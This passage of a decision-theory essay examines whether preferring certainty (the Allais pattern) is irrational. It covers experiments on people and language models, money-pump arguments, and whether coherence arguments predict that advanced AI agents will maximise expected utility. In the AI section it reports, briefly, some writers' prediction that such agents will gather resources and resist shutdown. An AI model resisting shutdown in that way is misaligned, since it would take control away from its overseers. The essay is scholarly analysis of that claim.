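*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data for each axiom separately. The tendency to correct choices was clear for transitivity and for the rule that adding an unchosen option shouldn't change a choice, but not for independence. In an online version devoted to independence, 75% of participants chose the axiom and 25% chose its opposite. Those who broke the rule they had chosen changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether that rule was independence or its opposite. The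 paper also cites a 2024 study by Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse, in which violations of independence persisted after people read Savage's arguments.

This makes it hard to treat the Allais choices as slips that people would gladly correct, but it doesn't show that the choices are reasonable. Bayle and colleagues also found no clear tendency to correct violations of stochastic dominance, a rule that even Allais accepted. The researchers suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation when the axiom involves complicated lotteries.

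Other ways of identifying mistakes don't settle whether valuing certainty is one. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods: finding specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in related problems that have an objectively best answer. The three methods classified different risky choices as mistakes, so they lead to different conclusions about which attitudes to risk are legitimate. Experiments can show that someone misread a lottery or would have chosen differently after reflection, but not that a person who understands everything and still wants the guarantee ought not to want it.

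### Language models

Researchers have borrowed many of these problems to test language models, often with less care about what the problems measure. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reported human-like biases in models trained to follow instructions, including early GPT-3 and T5 models. These models are now several generations old. The paper describes a certainty test with two conditions. In one, people choose between two gambles. In the other, the gamble with the lower average payout is replaced by a sure payment of that average.

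A shift towards the sure payment in this test may be ordinary risk aversion, which doesn't violate independence. An Allais problem is a stricter test because it changes both options in a way that shouldn't change an expected utility maximiser's choice.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility more directly. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, estimated a utility for each outcome, and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The two were closer in larger, more capable models. This is evidence that such models are more consistent, but a model with a small average error could still show an Allais pattern, because a slight bonus for certainty is enough to produce one. To detect that bonus, a researcher would have to check whether the errors tend to go in one direction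 when an outcome is certain.

Other results were less favourable to expected utility. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google, over gambles with three possible prizes. Neither expected utility theory nor the later version of prospect theory matched these preferences. The paper tested prospect theory with only one set of parameter values, so other values might have fitted better.

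Wording may also matter. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models newly written scenarios, to avoid problems that might have appeared in their training data, and then presented the same kind of decision in purely mathematical terms. The premise is that models acquire human attitudes to risk along with human language. If so, a model's answer to a story about an investment may reveal little about how it would handle the same numbers in a table.

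Recent models mostly choose the option with the higher average payout. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) gave nine models choices between a gamble and a sure sum. The table combines the results for five of them: Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5 nano.

| Average payout of the gamble | Share of trials in which the models gambled |
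|---|---|
| Higher than the sure sum | 94.3% to 99.9% |
| Lower than the sure sum | 0.2% to 10.0% |

When the gamble's average payoff equalled the sure sum, most of the nine models preferred the sure sum and gambled in 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. The older GPT-4o mini gambled in 56.6%. Prospect theory gave the best statistical fit for eight models, partly because it could account for this preference. No theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick well.

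Choosing the sure sum in a tie doesn't require placing a special value on certainty. A very slightly concave utility function would lead to the same choice, and so would a rule of picking the sure option when the two are otherwise equal. A model that follows average payouts this closely should also choose B and D in Allais's original problem, because B is worth $390,000 more than A on average. Those choices would satisfy independence, but the problem would barely have tested the model's attitude to certainty.

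A better test would first find, for each model, a gamble that it chooses about as often as a sure sum. It could then lower the chances, or replace the sure sum with a 99% chance, and repeat each question many times in different words. That would separate a certainty bonus from a smooth curve and from noise, as in the human experiments. It would also help to ask models to reason step by step in some trials and answer immediately in others, since a preference for certainty may appear only when a model doesn't calculate averages.

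A human-like answer from a model is also hard to interpret. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) illustrates this with the St. Petersburg game, in which the average payout is infinite but people will pay only a modest sum to play. A model may also bid a modest sum, either because it evaluates the risk coherently or because it gives the kind of answer people give. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the game's structure and see whether the bids change sensibly.

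The same caution applies to predicting what an AI agent will do. Andreoni and Sprenger's students took home the money they chose, whereas a model that picks "$1 million for sure" in a questionnaire receives nothing either way. An agent may have to choose between a dependable method and one that usually gives better results, and its training on such tasks could affect that choice more than what it has learned about imaginary lotteries. McGranaghan and colleagues found in a 2026 experiment that people's valuations strongly predicted their later choices. Researchers would need to make a similar comparison between an agent's answers and the risks it takes in real tasks before using questionnaires to predict its behavior.

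## Can an agent that values certainty be led into a sure loss?

Since experiments can't settle whether wanting the guarantee is a mistake, defenders of expected utility have looked for tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. The best known is the money pump, a series of offers in which an agent that follows its own preferences at every step pays for something it could have kept for free.

### The switch game

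Yudkowsky used the options in his 2008 blog post to build a money pump for the Allais pattern. The player prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 (2B) to a 34% chance of $24,000 (2A), but prefers $24,000 for sure (1A) to a 33/34 chance of $27,000 (1B).

At noon, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05, he looks at a switch. If the switch is set to A, he pays $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it lands on 34, in which case he pays nothing.

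In Yudkowsky's example, before noon the player faces gamble 2A if the switch is set to A and 2B if it is set to B. A low roll at noon removes the 66% chance of nothing that the two gambles share, so A becomes 1A and B becomes 1B. The switch starts at A. The player prefers 2B to 2A, so before noon she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die shows 12, which is a low roll. She prefers 1A to 1B, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A. She has now paid two cents, and the switch is where it started.

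The switch is back where it started, and the player is two cents poorer. If the die had shown more than 34, she would have won nothing and lost one cent. Whatever the die shows, she does worse than if she had left the switch alone.

This pump needs only one round. The player makes each of the two Allais choices once, can win at most one prize, and has already lost money when the game ends. The pump therefore avoids an objection that some readers raised in the comments on *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky's second follow-up to the post. They argued that we can't infer anything about a series of choices from a preference about a single choice. People who played a million times would go by the average payout, they said, so a pump that needs many rounds would never start.

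The loss can be much larger than two cents. Suppose the player values money in proportion to its amount but adds a certainty bonus of $3,000 to any guaranteed sum. Before noon, 2B is worth $8,910 to her and 2A is worth $8,160, so she would pay up to $750 to move the switch to B. After a low roll, the guaranteed $24,000 is worth $27,000 to her and 1B is worth about $26,206, so she would pay up to $794 to move it back.

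### Looking ahead

The player loses because she treats each offer as if it were the last. Comparing all the plans at the start doesn't help her, because the plan she likes best is to move the switch to B and leave it there. She would pay the first penny with that intention, then change her mind after a low roll.

Predicting the change of mind does help. One reader of Yudkowsky's post reasoned that he would pay to move the switch back to A anyway, so he might as well leave it there and save his pennies. Decision theorists call this backward induction. The agent works out what it would choose at the last step and uses that prediction when choosing at the step before.

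With foresight, the player keeps her money but ends up with 2A, when she would rather have paid a penny for 2B. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump that works against an agent who violates independence even if she has foresight. This contradicts *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on LessWrong, which concludes that foresight makes such an agent immune to money pumps.

### Paying for what you already have

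Here is Gustafsson's pump with Yudkowsky's numbers. The switch now starts at B, so the player already has the lottery she prefers, and she knows in advance what an exploiter will offer her:

- Before noon, the exploiter offers to go away for a penny.
- If she refuses and the noon roll is low, the exploiter will offer to move the switch to A for free.

The player reasons backward from the last choice. After a low roll she would prefer the guaranteed $24,000 to 1B, so she would accept the free move. If she refuses to pay the penny, she will therefore end up with 2A. If she pays, she will end up with 2B less a penny, which she prefers, so she pays. But she started with 2B and could have kept it for free by refusing both offers. Whatever the dice show, she ends up a penny worse off than if she had.

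We can now compare three kinds of player in the two games:

| How the player chooses | Switch game | Gustafsson's pump |
|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer in isolation | Loses one or two pennies | Ends up with 2A, pays nothing |
| Predicts her later choices | Keeps 2A, pays nothing | Pays a penny for the 2B she already had |
| Sticks to the best plan | Pays a penny for 2B and keeps it | Keeps 2B, pays nothing |

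The shortsighted player escapes Gustafsson's pump because she sees no reason to pay the exploiter to leave. Only the player who sticks to her plan avoids exploitation in both games.

The same pump works on an agent that squares its chances, as in the best-known example of Buchak's theory, though the details differ. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, this agent prefers the sure million to option B, but it also prefers G, the 10/11 chance of $5 million, to a million. Suppose it holds the sure million, and an exploiter will offer to exchange the million for G if one of the first eleven balls comes up. The agent knows that it would accept, which would turn its sure million into option B, so it will pay the exploiter not to make the offer. If its utility is proportional to money up to a million, it will pay as much as $9,900, even though it would lose the guarantee only by accepting the offer.

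Gustafsson has another money pump that works against anyone who chooses A and D, whatever they think of G. The agent starts with a coin toss that gives it option C on heads and option B on tails. It can pay the exploiter a penny not to offer any trades. Otherwise, after the toss, the exploiter will offer to replace C with D, or B with A, for two pennies. The agent would accept either trade, so if it doesn't pay the penny, it ends up with a coin toss between D and A, less two pennies. But that toss offers the same chances as the original one between C and B: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The agent therefore pays one penny to avoid paying two, when it could have kept the same chances without paying anything.

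### What the pump assumes

Gustafsson assumes that an agent that prefers one thing to another must be willing to give up at least some small amount to get the thing it prefers. He also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. Finally, he assumes that if certain preferences would force an agent to do something irrational in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even if that one never arises, because he thinks being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter.

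The agent must also use backward induction, but Gustafsson needs only a modest version of it. Once she pays the penny, she has no more choices to make, so the argument doesn't have to assume that she would still trust her own judgement after making an irrational choice.

One could object that paying is sensible, since the player can't control what she will do after noon. Gustafsson agrees that paying makes sense given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they prevent her from keeping 2B for free.

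The pump with the switch rules out only preferences that reverse. An agent that prefers 1A to 1B but is indifferent between 2A and 2B would not pay the penny. To show that this agent is irrational, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and a weak form of stochastic dominance.

The most contentious assumption, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that only the options still open matter at each choice. It implies that, after a low roll, the player must choose between 1A and 1B just as she would if there had been no roll. Without separability, she could refuse the exploiter's free move because of what she planned before noon, and she would have no reason to pay the penny.

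### A loss or a purchase?

Another of Yudkowsky's readers said he would happily pay both pennies in the switch game. He compared them to insurance premiums, which he doesn't regret paying in years when he stays healthy. But insurance leaves you better off in some states of the world, while paying the two pennies doesn't change the prize in any state. The first penny buys a few minutes of holding a chance at $27,000, and the second buys certainty the player would have had for free if she had left the switch at A.

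Someone might enjoy those minutes. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an online essay about Gustafsson's book, describes a traveller who pays $1 to move from one city to another, $1 to move back, and so on a thousand times. The traveller is being exploited if all that matters is which city they are in, but not if they want to travel. Yudkowsky makes a similar concession in *Allais Malaise*, where he writes that if you care most about feeling good about your decision, any decision that feels good is the right one. But few people who choose A and D would say they do so to enjoy the minutes beforehand, because they want the guarantee itself.

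The guarantee may also help with planning, as it did for the relief agency. In a comment on the same post, Yudkowsky calls this the best argument he can think of for treating the Allais pattern as rational. If you know you will receive $24,000 in five years, you can borrow almost $18,000 today at 6% interest and be sure of repaying it. If the five minutes after noon were five years, the second penny would buy the player such a loan, which could be well worth having. But a player who wants the loan should leave the switch at A from the start, because she would then get it after a low roll without paying anything.

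Regret offers a better defence against Gustafsson's pump. Suppose the player would be miserable if she turned down a guaranteed $24,000 and then won nothing. If she refuses both offers, there is a 1% chance that this will happen. If she pays the penny, nobody will offer her a guaranteed $24,000, so she can't regret turning it down. For her, 2B without the later offer is a different and better lottery than 2B with it, and she has to pay the penny to get it. Whether this defence works depends on which differences between outcomes may count.

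Gustafsson says that people who dislike being pumped for its own sake should treat the option they could have kept as a sunk cost. But in his own pumps the agent pays at the first step, when nothing has been lost yet. He replies that we should look at the choices that would follow a refusal. An agent that has refused to pay at the start can no longer pay for something it could have kept, so its dislike of being pumped gives it no reason to turn down the later trade, and it would accept. Since it can foresee this, it knows from the beginning that it won't keep the free option, and should treat that option as already lost.

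This seems a good reply to someone who objects only to the pattern of the trades, but it doesn't work against the regretful player. When she decides whether to accept the $24,000, she can still avoid her future misery, and no series of trades could show that she ought to be indifferent to it.

### Refusing free information

Exploiters who know your preferences are rare, but the preferences that let them take your money can also make you avoid useful news.

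If receiving free information changes nothing else, an expected utility maximiser expects to do at least as well with it as without it, averaged over everything it might learn. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose the option it would have chosen in ignorance, and it will switch only if another option has a higher expected utility given what it has learned.

A player with Yudkowsky's preferences has no such assurance. Suppose she must choose between 2A and 2B, and a friend who has seen the noon roll offers to tell her whether it was low. If it was, she will take the guaranteed $24,000. If it wasn't, her choice makes no difference. So if she listens to the friend she ends up with 2A, though she prefers 2B, which she would get by choosing without knowing the roll. With a certainty bonus of $3,000, she would pay up to $750 not to be told.

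The agent that squares its chances has a similar problem when choosing between A and B. It would rather not know whether one of the first eleven balls came up, because if it learned that one had, it would exchange its million for G.

People sometimes have good reason to refuse news, as when someone decides against a genetic test because a bad result would be distressing and there is no treatment. The regretful player also has a reason, since the news would give her a sure thing to turn down. But a player who cares only about money, and gives extra weight to certainty, expects no distress. She avoids the news because she would act on it in a way she now disapproves of. If she could rely on herself to stick to a plan, she could listen and still choose 2B.

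This problem seems more serious to me than the loss of pennies, because it doesn't require an exploiter. Anyone who makes decisions over time will often have a chance to learn something before deciding.

### The same prizes in a different order

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond gave an argument for independence that needs neither an exploiter nor a fee. Two versions of the switch game illustrate it. In the early version, the player sets the switch before noon and can't change it. In the late version, she sets it after a low roll. In both, she can end up only with 2A or 2B.

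Hammond's argument has two main premises. The first is that acts should be judged by their consequences, which Hammond called an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of modern decision theory, as the philosopher Isaac Levi notes. Both versions of the game offer the same lotteries over consequences, so the player should choose the same lottery in each. The second premise, separability, is that in the late version she should treat the decision after a low roll as she would treat a fresh choice between 1A and 1B. If she prefers 1A, she will set the late switch to A, which gives her 2A overall, so by the first premise she must also choose 2A in the early version. Her preference between 1A and 1B therefore fixes her preference between 2A and 2B, as independence requires.

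The player with foresight rejects the first premise, since she gets 2B in the early version and 2A in the late one. The player who sticks to a plan gets 2B in both versions but rejects separability. *On The Independence Axiom* is therefore right that the two premises together imply independence, and that an agent can avoid exploitation without accepting both.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret. He asks when an agent's comparisons between pairs of consequences, which may be risky, could explain its behaviour in every finite decision tree as avoiding consequences it could have predicted it would regret. He proves that this is possible if and only if the comparisons are complete and transitive, and satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. Continuity is a separate assumption.

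Hammond uses "regrettable consequence" to mean the result of a mistake that should have been clear in advance, such as Savage's buyer paying too much for a car radio. He doesn't mean the pain of an unlucky draw, which in his view Bell, Loomes and Sugden in effect include in the description of the consequence. His theorem therefore allows regret to count, but it assumes that the same consequences can appear in any decision tree. The consequence "nothing, after refusing a sure $24,000" can occur only in a tree that contains the refusal, so this theorem has the same problem with impossible lotteries as other theorems.

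### Keeping to the plan

In a 1990 book, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended the player who sticks to her plan, and called her approach resolute choice. A resolute agent assesses the whole decision tree at the start, picks the best plan and carries it out without reconsidering. In Gustafsson's pump, a resolute agent refuses both offers and keeps 2B for free.

Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent has to act against its own preferences. After a low roll, it prefers the guaranteed $24,000, all things considered, but turns it down. If the agent avoids this conflict by changing its preferences when it adopts the plan, it escapes the money pump only by giving up its original preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them.

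Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, offers a way to keep to the plan without acting against one's preferences. He argues that a risk an agent has already run may still affect what she prefers, much as a meal you have eaten affects what you want next. After a low roll, the player has survived a 66% risk of getting nothing. She may then prefer 1B, even though she would take the $24,000 if offered the same choice without having run that risk.

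Machina's example is much like the one in which a mother tosses a coin for the car, except that the prize is a treat. Before the toss, the mother is indifferent about which of her two children gets it, but once Abigail has won, she wants Abigail to have it. Gustafsson gives the familiar reply that a treat won fairly is a different outcome from a treat simply handed over. If so, the example doesn't show that past risks matter in themselves.

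Machina's view also creates a difficulty for anyone who values certainty. Every offer of a sure million follows a long series of chance events, most of which could have prevented it. If the agent has to take account of all the risks it has run, the million was never certain. Suppose we ask an agent with a certainty bonus, years in advance, whether it would take A or B if somebody ever offered it the choice. Such an offer is very unlikely, so from that point of view neither option would guarantee anything. The bonus wouldn't apply, and the agent would plan to take B. If it keeps to that plan, it avoids the pump but turns down the guaranteed million that the bonus was supposed to favour.

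The agent could avoid this by planning only from the moment it learns about an offer. That is early enough to defeat Gustafsson's pump, since the agent knows about all the offers beforehand. But it would then need a reason to count the risks it runs after that moment and ignore the ones it ran before.

### A fair-minded couple

Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* gives probably the most appealing case of an agent that keeps to its plan. The agent is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if those were the only possibilities they would move to Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, and they will move there if he does. Bob would like California much better than either city, while Alice likes it about as much as Boston. Since this plan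 already favours Bob so much, they decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job.

This violates independence, because adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference. Garrabrant's rule explains why. It takes each person's expected utility and ranks the options by the geometric average, which for two people with equal weight means ranking them by the product. Here is an example with made-up utilities:

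| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.370 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |

Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They would accept if they compared the two cities afresh, but they refuse because they think Bob's good fortune in the cases where he gets the job still counts in Alice's favour. Garrabrant calls them "updateless" because they keep following the policy that looked best before they heard the news. He thinks that even if they had never discussed Atlanta and Boston beforehand, they should work out what they would have agreed and do that. *On Money-Pump Arguments* cites the same kind of reasoning as a reason to reject separability.

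The example shows that an agent can violate independence, know what it is doing and never pay for something it could have kept. It also gives the couple a reason to stick to their plan. Alice accepted a plan that favoured Bob in California on the understanding that it would otherwise favour her, so dropping it when her turn comes would be unfair to her. Bob might complain that he is making a sacrifice for a job he didn't get, but he had an 80% chance of getting it and would have kept the benefit if he had.

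Garrabrant thinks that a single person can treat different kinds of preference in the same way, for example by letting one prevail in some circumstances and another in the rest. Such a bargain is harder to find in the switch game. The player who turns down $24,000 after a low roll isn't repaying anyone for what would have happened after a high one, since a high roll pays nothing under either setting. Her only reason to keep to her plan is that, before noon, 2B seemed the better lottery.

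## What becomes of the coherence arguments about AI agents?

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about how people ought to choose, and writers on AI safety have also used them to predict how capable machines will choose. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that a system will act as an expected utility maximiser unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides between the cities. A capable system would presumably find its vulnerabilities and repair them.

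The best-known version of the argument comes from Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He imagines a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could have saved more lives with less money. To avoid all such waste, he has to act as if he put the same price on every life, even if he refuses to think about prices at all. (The rule is only approximate when a single option uses up much of the budget.)

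Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, sets out the general argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), in order to attack it:

- Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way.
- Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
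- So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Many writers add that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down. Yudkowsky is more cautious and predicts only that a very capable agent will look coherent to us. Perfect coherence is usually too hard to compute, but we won't be able to spot the agent's remaining mistakes.

### Where independence comes in

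Most of Yudkowsky's examples have no bearing on certainty. One is a diner whose pizza preferences are circular. Another is someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails, and who would therefore swap an apple for 0.8 of an apple however the coin lands. An agent can avoid both mistakes and still make the Allais choices. For example, someone who values each lottery at the lowest of several certainty equivalents has no circular preferences and uses ordinary probabilities.

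The argument therefore needs a separate step for independence, and Yudkowsky supplies it with another switch game. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a coin toss before it, so someone with these preferences will again pay a penny to move the switch and another to move it back. Yudkowsky advises asking whether the extra $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million, then gambling both times if it would and playing safe both times if it wouldn't.

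Yudkowsky considers two defences of the usual choices. The first is that certainty can help with planning. He replies that this benefit grows smoothly as confidence rises, and that there is nothing to plan in the one minute the game lasts. The second is that someone might value the feeling of certainty. He allows that this may just be a fact about what the person values, but he thinks that it doesn't fit into expected utility theory and that an agent outside the theory always follows dominated strategies.

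"Always" is too strong, because a player who sticks to her plan escapes both pumps described in the previous section, although she violates independence. And if a player values a minute of reassurance, she gets something for her two pennies, so her strategy isn't dominated. Yudkowsky makes a better point when he says that a minute of comfort is a poor reason to give up a chance at millions, but he is then criticizing what she values. An AI agent with the same values would not be making an error that greater intelligence would necessarily correct.

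Yudkowsky says that the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem is about policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. Under its assumptions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for *some* assignment of positive probabilities to the possible states of the world.

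The word "some" allows the Allais pattern. Suppose again that $5 million has a utility of 1.5. Option A is undominated, because it does better than B if ball 1 comes up. A also has the higher expected utility for anyone who gives ball 1 a 6% chance and balls 2 to 11 a 10% chance between them. D beats C on the stated chances. The policy "A from the first pair, D from the second" is therefore undominated too, and it maximises expected utility for someone who thinks ball 1 is likelier when the first pair is on offer. That would be a bizarre belief about an urn, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. To rule out the pattern, we must also require the agent to use the stated chances in both choices, and Wald's theorem doesn't justify that requirement.

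### Snapshots and histories

The coherence argument's predictions depend on how we describe outcomes. If outcomes are just sums of money, it predicts that advanced AI agents won't make the Allais choices, but an agent that values certainty may reject the axiom behind this prediction. If outcomes can also include certainty or regret, the agent can accept the axiom and still make those choices.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes the second possibility to its limit. If we know what action an agent would take after every possible history of observations and actions, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to that action and 0 to every other. The agent then earns the maximum at every step. A robot that constantly twitches maximises this kind of utility, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". The same is true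 of agents that make the Allais choices or the opposite ones.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem barely constrains an agent if we see only which history it brings about and each action has one predictable result. There are then no lotteries to compare, so the independence axiom rules nothing out. To describe the agent as maximizing utility, we need only rank the history it chose above those it didn't.

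Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, distinguishes utility functions over world-states, which describe the world at one moment, from those over world-trajectories, which are entire courses of events. A traveller who pays to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco has wasted money if she cares only about world-states, but perhaps not if she cares about the whole trip. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about world-states.

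Many ordinary goals concern trajectories, or how the world changes over time. Ngo imagines an author who wants somebody to read their book in every one of the next thousand years. No single snapshot of the world could show whether that happened. Even snapshots never repeat exactly, because a traveller who returns home is slightly older and remembers the trip. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions of coherence, but still endorsed the broad argument.

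An agent that regrets turning down a sure million and ending up with nothing clearly cares about its trajectory, since its bank balance would also be zero if it had never had the offer. An agent that values certainty for its own sake is harder to classify, because it cares about something that even a full history of events can leave out. A guaranteed million and a million won in a draw with a 99% chance of success may leave the agent in the same state, and a record of everything that happened may not show the difference unless it includes the chances.

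Ngo's point about memory matters less for software. Researchers can offer an AI agent one Allais choice, restore it from a copy saved beforehand, and offer it the other, so that it faces both from the same starting state. But they would still have to decide whether "nothing, after refusing a sure million" is the same outcome as "nothing".

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley's more basic objection is that nobody has proved the first premise of the argument. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to utility functions, and none of them involves exploitation. Dutch book arguments do show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but, as Thornley notes,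 assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill the gap, but they depend on premises about how agents choose. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. We can use his argument to predict how advanced AI agents will behave only if we assume they will choose this way. Thornley sees no good reason to assume this, because an agent that takes its past choices into account can protect itself from money pumps.

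Thornley's main example concerns completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. You might then swap the egg for the album, and later swap the album for the same egg with its resale price cut by a dollar, which leaves you worse off than when you started. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, once you have given up the egg, you keep the album. The policy never requires you to act against a preference, provided that your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming and you can reason backward from them.

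The player in the $24,000 game can't avoid the pump so easily, because sticking to her plan means turning down guaranteed money that she strictly prefers. It wouldn't help her to be unable to compare other things, such as eggs and albums, because the pump requires only that she have firm preferences about the four lotteries and the penny.

In the comments on Thornley's post, Yudkowsky replied that he could complete the agent's preferences by swapping its goods in whichever direction made the money pump work, since an agent with no preference between two goods shouldn't object to a swap. Thornley answered that his policy blocks those swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is neither an expected utility maximiser nor dominated, and remarked that a rock avoids domination only because it wants nothing. Thornley described an agent with a single preferential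 gap. This example is enough to answer the logical point, but it is far from a design for a useful machine.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in a comment on Thornley's post that hardly any of the writers it criticises had made such a strong claim. He said that a powerful AI could depart from expected utility in one tiny respect that never comes up, and the case for worrying about it would be unchanged. Thornley replied that he was denying even the weaker claim that every such agent would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

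Habryka's remark helps distinguish the ways an AI agent might value certainty. A bonus that applies only at a probability of exactly 1 would almost never affect the agent's behaviour, because almost nothing outside a thought experiment is guaranteed. By contrast, an agent that squares its chances would behave differently from an expected utility maximiser every day.

### Agents that care about what happens next

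Coherence arguments have force for agents that care mainly about resources or future states of the world. This is a more modest position than the claim that the arguments settle how AI will behave, but it doesn't treat them as empty. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Robert has such preferences, unlike the twitching robot. Omohundro assumed that an AI would have them too, since he defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

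Shah accepts part of this. He expects that an agent with an explicit utility function inside it would usually pursue goals, since the function would have to be fairly simple. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) adds that if it is useful for an outside observer to model an agent as a maximiser, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed. Shah's all-purpose utility function isn't useful in this way, because we can't write it down for the twitching robot unless we already know every twitch.

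An agent that cares only about future resources can still violate independence. Buchak's cautious agent, for example, may care about nothing but money and still give extra weight to the worst result. But the coherence argument is strongest against an agent that looks only to the future, because that agent lacks the easiest way to avoid being pumped, which is to stick to a plan. Once the die has landed, it has no reason to follow a plan it made beforehand, so Gustafsson's pump works on it.

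Even so, a program may be able to fix the problem by binding itself, without giving up its taste for certainty. Suppose the player who adds a bonus of $3,000 to any guaranteed sum were a program. Before noon, she would pay up to $750 to alter her own code so that she left the switch at B. But she wouldn't want to delete the bonus, because she would then take the gamble in a straight choice between 1A and 1B, and she now considers the gamble worse. By her own standards, she would do best to make herself stick to her plans and keep her liking for guarantees. An agent that removes its vulnerabilities can therefore become resolute rather than an expected utility maximiser.

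In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI instead of relying on expected utility alone. He adds that a formal model of how an AI makes decisions will sometimes matter less than knowing what goals, if any, it is likely to develop. This applies to an agent that values certainty, because we can't tell whether paying for a guarantee is a waste until we know what the agent wants.

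### Would anything make the agent change?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments may discourage a behaviour without ruling it out. An agent could have a utility function that rewards going round in circles, but few agents do, and any others that go round in circles would gain by stopping.

Grace has also asked why an incoherent agent should see it that way. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It sells an apple for $1, buys it back for $2 and is a dollar poorer, although neither trade seemed bad to it. By repeating such trades in either direction, it can move between any two combinations of apples and dollars without making a trade it minds, so in effect it values them all equally. It therefore has no more reason to become coherent than to become less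 coherent.

People who make the Allais choices are not so badly off. The player in the switch game prefers more money to less, and she can see that she would have done better to leave the switch alone. So she has a reason to change something, even if she would rather change how she keeps to her plans than how she feels about guarantees.

Training can change an agent even if the agent sees no reason to change. In reinforcement learning, a training program makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn high rewards. Suppose the reward is the number of dollars won. A model that always picks the sure $24,000 earns that amount per round, while a model that always takes the gamble averages about $26,206 over many rounds, so training will favour the gamble. It will also favour 2B over 2A. The average reward over many rounds is found by multiplying each possible reward by how often it occurs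 and adding the results, which is the expected utility formula with rewards in place of utilities. Training of this kind therefore pushes a model towards independence without anyone running a money pump.

The push can be weak. If the rewards in Allais's problem are 0, 1 and 1.5, B earns only 0.04 more than A on average, and B's results vary a good deal. The difference reaches twice the typical error in the average only after more than 80 rounds of B. A large training run could easily include that many, but only if somebody included choices of this sort.

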